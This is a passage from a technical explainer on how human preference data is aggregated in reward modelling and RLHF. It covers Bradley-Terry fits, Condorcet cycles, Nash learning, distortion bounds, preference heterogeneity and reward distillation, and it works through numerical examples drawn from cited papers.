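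The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted win rates. If each of the three headache answers represents a third of the space, the four cautious versions share a weight of one third. The cautious answer then ranks first again, with roughly its original reward.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested this on text, using GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of reviewers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest after they added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the averages stayed roughly the same. They designed the example to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice, and they note that real descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly by topic.

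The weighting also requires a measure of similarity. The Paris study used the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The guarantee assumes that reviewers value similar responses similarly. That is reasonable for paraphrases, but an embedding might place "take 400 mg" very close to "take 4,000 mg". The two would then share a weight as if they were duplicates, and the comparisons that reveal the dangerous dose would count for less. The receiver will often choose the embedding, so it should ask the sender about cases where a small change in wording matters a lot.

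### Overruling a unanimous panel

When a Bradley-Terry model can set each response's reward independently, it at least preserves unanimous preferences. If every reviewer prefers $y$ to $y'$, then any reviewer who prefers $y'$ to a third response also prefers $y$ to that response. So $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every alternative and gets the higher reward.

A real reward model computes all its rewards with the same parameters. This lets it score responses that nobody has judged, but it also means that changing one reward changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response, can reverse a preference that every reviewer shares. The result covers Bradley-Terry and a broad family of similar training objectives, and it holds even if the receiver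 has every reviewer's complete ranking.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example of what goes wrong. In a version with concrete numbers, a reward model scores answers by detail and clarity. All the reviewers value each unit of detail at half a point and each unit of clarity at one point. They compare three answers, with features measured relative to a plain one.

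| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to every reviewer | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Clear | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the clear answer to the plain one, but the fitted model gives the clear answer a lower score. The model has one weight for detail and one for clarity, and their squares must add up to one. Two of the three comparisons involve the detailed answer, and the model fits those best with nearly all of its weight on detail (0.998, against 0.055 for clarity). The clear answer scores lower because it has slightly less detail than the plain one.

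Without the limit, the model could fit all three preferences by making both weights large. But disagreement among reviewers keeps the weights small even if nobody sets a limit, because every disputed pair has votes on both sides, and a large score gap in either direction incurs a large penalty. Disputed preferences can then override a unanimous one if they are more numerous or involve bigger differences between the answers.

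Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters are bounded. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, so quadratic rewards need 8 and tenth-degree rewards need 112. A flexible enough reward model could therefore avoid the failure on any particular list of responses, but a language model can write far more responses than a reward model can score independently.

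In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often linear rewards reverse real preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In these data, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic. They fitted linear rewards to rankings from 500 questions at a time, representing each statement as an embedding of 768 numbers, and counted how many preferences each fit reversed.

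| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Their method directly penalizes the reward model for each majority preference it gets wrong. The comparison somewhat favors their method, since Bradley-Terry isn't designed to follow majorities and the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they used for fitting. Still, reversing one in 45 unanimous preferences is a real failure for a sender whose reviewers agree about little except safety. Most developers also train the network that produces the features, which should make reversals rarer on the training data than in this test.

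Ge and colleagues prove that any method that fits a linear reward using only the majority's choices can overrule a unanimous panel. They propose a method that avoids this by filling the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can still put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The method assumes that a linear reward could express each reviewer's own ranking. It also requires the receiver to know which preferences were unanimous, which majority labels don't record.

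Changing the data may help instead. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and the responses in each pair are equally far apart, a linear reward ranks one response above another whenever everyone prefers it, even if nobody compared the two. The reward can still go against a majority. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the result gives a receiver some reason to collect more comparisons of the kinds its data lack.

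### When majorities go in circles

Sometimes no ranking can satisfy every majority. Suppose three reviewers rank the headache answers from best to worst. The first ranks them thorough, cautious, brief; the second ranks them cautious, brief, thorough; and the third ranks them brief, thorough, cautious. Two of the three prefer thorough to cautious, two prefer cautious to brief, and two prefer brief to thorough. Each reviewer is consistent, but the group's preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

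Every answer here has an average win rate of 50%, so Bradley-Terry gives them all the same reward, and training leaves the base model's behavior unchanged. Taking the majority vote on each pair of answers first gives the same result, since each answer wins one comparison and loses one. The receiver would conclude that the lab doesn't care which answer the model gives, even though all three reviewers have clear and incompatible favorites.

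Xing gives an exact test for whether any set of rewards can reproduce a set of preferences. The log odds must add up to zero around every loop. In the example, each of the three steps around the loop has log odds of $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the total is 2.08 and no rewards fit.

Preferences can fail this test even when the majorities agree on a single ranking. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but reviewers attend more closely to some differences between them than to others. B and C might share a format that makes C's flaw easy to see, while A is written so differently that its advantages are hard to see. The table uses a value of 0.2 for Xing's scale factor.

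| Pair | True value gap | Attention | Actual log odds | Reviewers who choose the better response | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% | −0.11 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.52 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.63 |

The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the fitted rewards are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so B, the second-best response, ranks first. If a single reward explained these choices, the log odds of A over C would be the sum of the log odds of A over B and B over C, which is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. They are 0.2, which leaves a discrepancy of 1. For log odds this small, Bradley-Terry acts much like a least-squares fit and spreads the discrepancy about evenly over the three pairs. The log odds for each pair shift by about a third, which is enough to reverse the narrow preference for A over B.

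The Borda scores put B ahead of A for the same reason. B wins 59% of its comparisons on average and A wins 55%, because B beats C by a wide margin. Here the receiver would do better to find the majority winner of each pair first, which puts A on top. Margins are useful when they reflect how many people hold each view, but they mislead when they mostly reflect how easy a difference is to notice.

To see whether real preferences fail the test, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The full dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which were 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left a connected group of 32 models and 74 pairs, with 15,001 decisive votes.

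Xing then split the squared log odds into a part that one score per model could explain and a cyclic part that no scores could explain. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Random variation in the votes would produce some cycles even if a single set of scores were correct, but in simulations of that case, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that no single score per model fully explains the votes.

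The misfit is also small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, about as much as predicting an even split when the true split is 53.4 to 46.6. Xing's rough correction for noise in the vote counts reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits. The evidence for a misfit is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, because noise alone would then produce such a result about 6% of the time.

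The test doesn't show what causes the cycles. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could pooling votes across many users and prompts. Pooling could also hide cycles, because a model's overall record averages over thousands of questions, so larger cycles on a few contentious prompts might barely show. The Arena result suggests that a single reward loses little for a receiver that wants a generally better assistant, but it's less reassuring for one that wants to learn how the sender handles its most divisive questions.

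### Keeping the pairwise preferences

When preferences form a cycle, a receiver can choose how often to give each response instead of ranking them. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities chosen so that, if we draw one response from it and another from any other set of probabilities, reviewers prefer the lottery's response at least half the time. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

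For the three reviewers in the Condorcet cycle, the lottery gives each answer a third of the time. When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities differ too. Suppose 60% of a larger group prefer thorough to cautious, 60% prefer cautious to brief, and 70% prefer brief to thorough. The maximal lottery then gives the thorough answer 25% of the time, the cautious answer 50% and the brief answer 25%. Bradley-Terry would give the brief answer the highest reward because it beats the thorough answer by a wide margin, even though most people prefer the cautious answer to the brief one.

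If one response beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery always chooses it, so the panel of five would get the thorough answer every time. The lottery reflects unresolved disagreement only when the majorities form a cycle, so it doesn't give minorities a proportional share of the answers. Exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

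Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a whole language model. The receiver trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how many people would prefer one to the other, without giving either a score of its own. It then looks for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, the model trains against opponents made from its earlier versions. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. Developers usually keep ordinary RLHF's penalty for moving away from the base model.

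The sender must supply more data for this method than for a reward model. A hundred responses have a hundred rewards but 4,950 pairs, and without a ranking to connect them, the result for one pair is less useful for predicting the others. The receiver also needs the vote shares, because with only majority labels, the lottery in the last example would change from 25%, 50% and 25% to a third each. As training goes on, the model writes responses that no reviewer has seen, and the receiver must either trust the preference model to extrapolate or ask the sender for more judgments.

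Even with every pairwise preference, the receiver still doesn't know how the sender would settle a disagreement or how strongly each side feels. Given the same five rankings, Nash learning without the base-model penalty would always choose the thorough answer, while Bradley-Terry favors the cautious one. If the lab prefers compromise to majority rule, it has to say so, because its reviewers' labels would be the same either way.

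## What win rates hide about how strongly people care

Bradley-Terry training and Nash learning both work from win rates, the shares of people who prefer one response to another. A sender may instead want the receiver's model to do the most good on average, which depends on how much each person gains or loses. Social choice theorists have long studied how much information about people's preferences is needed to combine them sensibly.

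### From rankings to comparable utilities

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He wanted a rule to accept any individual rankings and always produce a complete, consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place that option higher. The group's ranking of two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow showed that the only rule that meets all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group's ranking follows one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants.

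Bradley-Terry training avoids dictatorship by giving up independence, so adding the brief headache answer could change which of the other two came first. Majority voting on each pair keeps independence, but it can produce a Condorcet cycle instead of a ranking.

From 1970 on, Amartya Sen and other economists studied what becomes possible when a rule for ranking options as a group can also use people's utilities. They classified the information available to the rule by which changes to the utilities must leave the group's ranking unchanged. Reward functions have similar invariances.

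| Information available | Changes that must not matter | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any change that keeps each person's own order | Arrow's theorem applies |
| Intensity within a person | A separate scale and added constant for each person | Arrow's theorem still applies |
| Gaps compared between people | One scale for everyone, but a separate constant for each person | Maximizing average utility |
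| Levels compared between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Putting the worst-off person first |

Measuring how strongly each person prefers one answer to another doesn't help if each person has their own unit. Suppose Ana values the thorough answer 10 points more than the cautious one, and Ben values the cautious answer 0.1 points more than the thorough one. We can rescale their utilities until both gaps equal 1, which leaves only the order of each person's preferences. We could gauge each gap by comparing it with the same person's gap to a third answer, but independence rules out using a third answer to rank these two.

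Averaging makes sense once we can compare Ana's gap with Ben's. We can do this with the Bradley-Terry model if we assume everyone's choices are equally noisy, so that a gap of 1 means the same thing for everyone. This is a substantial assumption, because a careful reviewer chooses more consistently than a hurried one with the same values and so would count for more. Even if we accept the assumption, the receiver still has to find out how large people's gaps are, and preference datasets often contain only one label from each anonymous person.

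### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between responses A and B. In a second population, 32.4% of people favor A by 4 log-odds units and the other 67.6% favor B by 1.

| Group | Share of its population | Gap in favor of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent people | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Supporters of A | 32.4% | 4 | 98.2% |
| Supporters of B | 67.6% | −1 | 26.9% |

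The win rate in the second population is also 50% (0.324 × 98.2% + 0.676 × 26.9%), but the average gap is about 0.62 in favor of A (0.324 × 4 − 0.676 × 1). A receiver with one label per person can't tell the two populations apart, so it has no reason to choose A in the second.

The win rate understates strong preferences because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time. A's supporters care four times as much as B's but count only about twice as much, because their chance of choosing A is 48 percentage points above 50%, while the chance for B's supporters is 23 points below. A can lose most comparisons and still be better on average. If its supporters made up 30% of the population, A would win only 48% of comparisons, but the average gap would favor it by 0.5.

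Halpern and colleagues note that this can happen under any noise model in which choice probabilities don't rise linearly with the utility gap. The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly linear for small gaps, so win rates are a good guide to average utility when nobody strongly prefers either option.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can get. Each person in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y) - u(z)))$, where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The number $\eta$ is therefore the largest log-odds gap anyone can have. (The paper calls it $\beta$, which here already stands for how cheap it is to move away from the base model.) The welfare $W(y)$ is the average utility of $y$ across the population, and the welfare of a policy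 is the average over its responses. The distortion of a method $f$ is

$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{D}}\, \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{\max_y W(y)}{\mathbb{E}[W(f(\text{labels from } n \text{ people}))]},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ ranges over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds a policy with the highest possible welfare, and a distortion of 2 means that it might achieve only half of that. Because $n$ goes to infinity, a shortage of labels plays no part.

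With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - 1/2} = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. To see why, let $\eta = 4$ and suppose there are 100 answers to a question about a common drug. One of them warns of a rare interaction. The 2.03% of people at risk value that answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else finds the warning a slight nuisance, so they value it at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.01. The warning has an average utility of about 0.0203 and every other answer about 0.0098, so the warning is 2.07 times as good. Yet every pair of answers splits 50–50. The receiver can only guess which of the 100 is the best, and it will nearly always guess wrong.

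Nash learning achieves this lowest possible distortion. The proof puts an upper limit on how much a win rate can flatter a response. For any responses $y$ and $z$,

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\leq\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,W(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,W(z).$$

The coefficient of $W(y)$ is the slope of the choice curve at its steepest, and the coefficient of $W(z)$ is its average slope over the whole range of utilities. The same inequality holds for policies. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every alternative, including the policy with the highest welfare. If $y$ is the Nash policy and $z$ is the highest-welfare policy, the left side is at least zero, so the highest welfare is at most $D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's welfare.

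Ordinary reward training without a base-model penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score. The proof then uses the inequality twice, once to compare that response with the average response in the pool and once to compare the average with the best response. This gives an upper bound of $D(\eta)^2$.

| η | How often people choose their best response over their worst, at most | Lowest possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for reward training |
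|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The exact figure for reward training is unknown. Gölz and colleagues prove that with three or more responses it is always worse than the figure for Nash learning, and that for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, roughly twice the Nash figure. All these bounds keep growing as people choose more consistently, because their labels then carry less information about how much they care.

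These are worst cases, and the drug example needs a population that fits the numbers almost exactly, so the table is useful mainly as a warning about which questions are risky. Win rates lose very little when people disagree only mildly about wording, but they can miss most of what matters when a few people have a great deal at stake, as they often do in medicine.

### When the policy must stay near the base model

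Gölz and colleagues model the usual penalty for departing from the base model as a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and compare each method's policy with the best policy within that limit. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under the limit. Reward training can do far worse than it does without the limit, because its distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

The problem arises when the sender's comparisons include answers that the receiver's base model rarely writes. Suppose there are three answers to the headache question and $\eta = 5$.

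| Answer | Utility to 95% of people | Utility to 5% of people | Average utility | Win rate against the thorough answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |
| Brief | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.2% |
| Home remedy | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.6% |

Suppose 98% of the answers in the sender's comparisons are thorough, 1% are brief, and 1% suggest the home remedy. 69% of people prefer the brief answer to the home remedy, but the two are rarely compared directly. Each is almost always compared with the thorough answer, and there the home remedy does slightly better because a few people strongly prefer it. Reward training therefore ranks the home remedy above the brief answer.

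This does no harm if the receiver's model can learn to give the thorough answer. But suppose its base model gives the brief answer and the home remedy about equally often and almost never gives the thorough one. The limit can allow the model to choose freely between the first two but prevent it from giving the third often. The trained model then recommends the home remedy, for an average utility of 0.05 when 0.19 was possible, a distortion of 3.8. With $\eta = 10$, only 0.03% of people supporting the home remedy, and a pool that is 99.98% thorough answers, the same construction gives a distortion of more than 300. If the sender also chooses which responses to pair, instead of drawing both independently from one pool, no bound based on $\eta$ holds.

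Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the base model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) give a much more favorable answer in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the earlier paper. They argue that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the base model produces, not from reinforcement learning from human feedback itself. In what they call a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows in proportion to $\eta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the base model. In the headache example, a base model that gives the thorough answer once in a million times would make $B$ at least 13.8. When the comparison data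 matches the base model's distribution, reward training achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor.

The two papers don't contradict each other. Both assume Bradley-Terry choices and judge policies by average utility, but Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, while Oko and colleagues measure how the loss depends on it. Oko and colleagues also study a version of reward training that clips rewards to reduce the effect of extreme scores. Their result holds only up to a constant, so Nash learning could still be noticeably better, for example by achieving twice the welfare.

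The favorable case is fairly realistic for a developer working alone, who can have reviewers compare answers from the model about to be trained. It is less realistic when organizations share a published preference dataset, because the answers usually come from the sender's models and the receiver's base model may write very different ones. The receiver can fix much of this mismatch by sampling answers from its own model and asking the sender to compare them.

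In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) estimated how much welfare a real population loses. They used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare on ratings they had held back. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78% of the welfare that the best single policy for that group would have given. Serving different groups different responses reduced the worst-off group's distortion to 1.08. Their method guarantees each group the bound $D(\eta)$ as labels accumulate, even when the groups overlap, and does better if a group's members share a favorite response. Coffee is a low-stakes matter of taste, so these figures may understate the loss for medical or political questions.

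### Inequality needs linked answers

Average utility isn't the only reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a sender that cares about equality would choose the first. One measure that favors equality is Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning), which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. For two people, the first response scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 3 × 1 = 3. Another is the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.5, the first response scores 2 and the second 1.5.

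One comparison per person can't support such goals. Suppose half the population wants detailed answers and the other half wants terse ones just as strongly. Comparisons between detailed and terse answers then split 50–50, as they would if nobody cared. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this case of equal and opposite preferences to prove that a single two-way choice per person never determines the mix of preferences in a population, however many people answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the related question of whether disagreement in the labels reflects lasting differences between people or indifference that a forced choice hides.

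Asking each person twice helps show how strongly people care. Suppose each person answers two separate questions about detail, and everyone who cares has a gap of 3. Someone who wants detail chooses it both times with probability 0.95² and rejects it both times with probability 0.05², so their two answers match 91% of the time. For people who don't care, the answers match only 50% of the time. The receiver can now tell a deeply divided population from an indifferent one, even though their win rates are the same.

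But asking each person the same question twice wouldn't always show the receiver which response has the higher welfare. In the population where 32.4% of people strongly favor A, two answers from the same person would agree 72% of the time, but they would agree just as often in a mirror-image population where the same minority strongly favors B. Three answers from each person would be enough to tell the populations apart. In the first population, 32% of people would choose A all three times and 26% would choose B all three times, and in the mirror image these figures would be reversed.

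Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show how a receiver needs fewer answers if it varies the questions. They describe each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, which they call the person's type. The person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. Under their assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how unequal people's utilities are. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types.

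The first of these results seems to clash with the bound of Gölz and colleagues, under which one comparison per person always risks a loss, but the two rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues give every person's type the same length, so the squares of the weights add up to one. Somebody who cares a lot about detail must care less about other things, and nobody can care more overall than anyone else. In Sen's terms, this supplies the comparison between people that the labels lack. The receiver must also be able to ask about every possible trade-off between features, such as a little more detail for a lot less clarity. The average direction of all the questions to which people say yes then points toward the average type, and with two features it is exactly 2/π times the average type.

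Two answers per person reveal the rest because both depend on the same person's type. For instance, the receiver can see whether the people who want detail also want caution. In principle, it can then aim for any goal that depends on the distribution, including Nash welfare if all utilities are positive. However, recovering finer features of the distribution takes many more people. The two-answer results also hold when people choose noisily, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

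Developers often unintentionally prevent receivers from linking each reviewer's answers. Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically leave out which reviewer gave which label. A sender can protect reviewers' privacy and still preserve these links by replacing each name with a random code.

The receiver also has to use the links. Gölz and colleagues prove that with two or more comparisons per person, the lower bound $D(\eta)$ still applies to reward training, Nash learning and any other method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every alternative by majority vote. If slightly fewer people were at risk in the drug example, the warning would lose narrowly to each of the other 99 answers but still be about twice as good on average. A method that maximizes welfare would have to choose it, which these methods would rarely do. The receiver should ask whether the sender is comfortable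 overruling a majority in every comparison for the sake of a small group with a lot at stake, because senders will differ on this.

### Choosing among three

Asking people to choose one of three responses can replace the second question. Suppose half the population wants detail and half wants terseness, and each person's utilities, in log-odds units, are 3 for their favorite answer, 0 for a medium answer and −3 for the opposite one. Any two of the answers still split 50–50. But when people choose among all three, the medium answer wins only 5% of the time because both camps avoid it, compared with 33% in a population that doesn't care. A receiver who sees only pairwise results can't detect this difference.

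Chidambaram and colleagues show that, with unlimited people, one choice among three responses from each person is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences. They rely on an earlier econometrics theorem, which assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that everyone chooses by the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model. The responses must vary enough along every feature, including combinations where all three are nearly alike, and the responses people see must not depend on their preferences. The distribution of weights cannot have very heavy tails, because those would leave it undetermined even if all its averages were known.

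They tested the idea with simulated users who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. An algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best of these models predicted each personality's preferences.

| Personality | Two-way choices | Three-way choices | Types known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
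| First | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices worked better than two-way choices for the opposed personalities, where two-way choices should fail in theory, but slightly worse for the third. All the results were well below what was possible with known types. Identifying a distribution is much easier with unlimited data than with a realistic amount.

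When a model offers people several options, it also matters which options the same people tend to like. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's utilities follow a bell curve and that liking one option can go with liking or disliking another. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, while rankings or best-of-three choices can, once we fix a zero point and a scale for the utilities. On a set of sushi preferences, the standard model without correlations recommended fatty tuna and regular tuna for a menu of two. The model trained on best-of-three choices recommended tuna and sea urchin, a divisive choice that tends to appeal to people who don't care for tuna, and more people found their favorite on that menu.

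However, predictions of individual choices improved only modestly. On the sushi rankings where every participant had ranked every item, accuracy rose from 66% to 68%, and on most of the film and joke ratings it barely changed. People often agreed about which options were good, and a single average score captured that agreement.

### Utility levels stay hidden

Some egalitarian goals remain out of reach however many comparisons each person makes. Choices reveal how much better one response is for a person than another, but not how well off the person is with either. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to help whoever is worst off, and two people have these utilities in two possible cases:

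| | Ana, response A | Ana, response B | Ben, response A | Ben, response B | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |
| Second case | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | A |

In both cases, Ana prefers A by 0.1 and Ben prefers B by 0.1, so each person's choice probabilities stay the same. Adding more responses wouldn't help, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities never affects what they choose. In Sen's classification, helping the worst-off requires comparing people's utility levels, but even perfect knowledge of everyone's choices would let us compare at most the gaps between utilities. Nash welfare has a similar problem, since multiplying utilities only makes sense if zero means the same thing for everyone.

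The receiver needs other evidence about who is badly off. A sender that runs a health service may already have it, for example in records of which patients have no doctor to ask when a model's answer is too brief.

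## What reward scores add, and what copying a reward model loses

A receiver who has only comparisons has to work out how much better one response is than another, usually from how often reviewers disagree. A sender with a reward model or another grader can state the difference as a number. But some of this added information can be lost when the receiver trains on the number or builds a cheaper copy of the grader.

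### Three ways to report the same judgment

Suppose the sender's reward model scores two answers. The sender could share the scores, the probability that a reviewer would prefer the first answer, or just a label for the better one. The scores below are in log-odds units, so the Bradley-Terry model converts their differences into probabilities.

| Scores | Preference probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
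| 2 and 1 | 73% | First is better |
| 2 and −1 | 95% | First is better |
| −4 and −5 | 73% | First is better |

The label is the same in every row. The probability shows that the gap is larger in the middle row, but only the scores show that both answers in the last row are poor. When both are poor, the sender might want the model to do something else entirely. The scores can show that both answers are poor only if the grader applies the same standard to every prompt, and training a reward model on comparisons alone does not ensure that.

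A pair of scores gives the gap between them directly, while estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 labels from noisy reviewers.

Scores also have weaknesses. Marks out of ten aren't in log-odds units, so the receiver has to work out how to convert them. If reviewers prefer answers that score two points higher 73% of the time, each point equals about 0.5 in log-odds. Graders also round their scores, which can create ties. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Some of those pairs may be real ties, and in others the scale may have been too coarse to show the difference.

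### Matching score differences

In reward model distillation, the receiver trains a new reward model or policy to reproduce an existing reward model's scores. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version for policies in response to a problem with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO is a popular method that trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

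DPO uses the fact that the standard objective's best policy multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$. Working backward, any policy $\pi$ has an implicit reward,

$$r_\pi(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards fit the labels under Bradley-Terry. But most pairs in a real dataset have only one label. If neither response appears in any other pair, nothing contradicts that label, so no finite reward gap fits best, as with majority labels. Fisch and colleagues prove that the best fit then makes the preferred response infinitely more likely than the rejected one, relative to the base model, for any value of $\beta$. A stronger penalty for leaving the base model can slow this down but can't change where it ends.

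A model can fit the labels even if it rarely gives the preferred response. A policy would perfectly fit a single label if it never gave the cautious headache answer, gave the thorough one once in a billion times, and wrote gibberish the rest of the time.

Distillation replaces the label with a score difference. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the policy's penalty is

$$\Big(\big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \big[r_\pi(y_1) - r_\pi(y_2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

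and training minimizes its average over many pairs. Suppose the thorough answer scores 2 points more than the brief one, $\beta = 1$, and the base model gives the two answers 20% and 50% of the time. The penalty is zero when the odds of thorough over brief have risen from 0.4 to $0.4e^2$, or about 3. An implicit gap of 3 costs as much as a gap of 1, so the policy has a definite target and no reason to run off to infinity.

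Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing this penalty gives the same policy as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. The rewards don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the pairs must cover every prompt and every possible response, and the base model must give each response some probability. No real dataset comes close to covering that much. If the pairs include only the thorough and brief answers, the penalty fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not how often the model gives either, so the gibberish could in principle return.

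Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models on the same labels that DPO used, so the scores couldn't contain anything about the reviewers that the labels lacked. The scores helped because a reward model fits many pairs together, which keeps one label from implying an infinite gap. A receiver that gets scores from the sender's own reward model does gain information, because those scores also reflect labels the receiver has never seen.

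To test the method, the researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of summaries and used it to relabel all the pairs, so that they knew the true reward. They then chose sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The distilled policies earned higher oracle scores than the DPO policies when the labels favored short summaries or strongly favored long ones. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no such skew, distillation from a single reward model made almost no difference. Its policy and the DPO policy each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, with a language model as the judge.

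### What the distillation experiments measure

A copied reward model can agree with the original, do well on a benchmark, or produce a good policy, and these outcomes are easy to confuse. An organization passing on its values should care a lot about agreement with the original, but experiments mostly report benchmark performance and policy quality.

In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores add to labels when a small reward model learns from a large language model. They took 10,000 prompts from the public Skywork preference dataset, discarded its answers and labels, and had four open models write new answers. GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B then judged the answers, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model learned from the judgments. The table shows how often the reward model picked the better answer on two benchmarks as the researchers added parts of their method one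 at a time.

| Training signal | GPT-4o: RewardBench | GPT-4o: RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B: RewardBench | Qwen3-14B: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 70.3% | 55.9% | 71.8% | 56.7% |
| Score differences | 72.7% | 57.3% | 75.7% | 59.5% |
| + minimally corrected answers | 76.8% | 58.8% | 78.7% | 61.5% |
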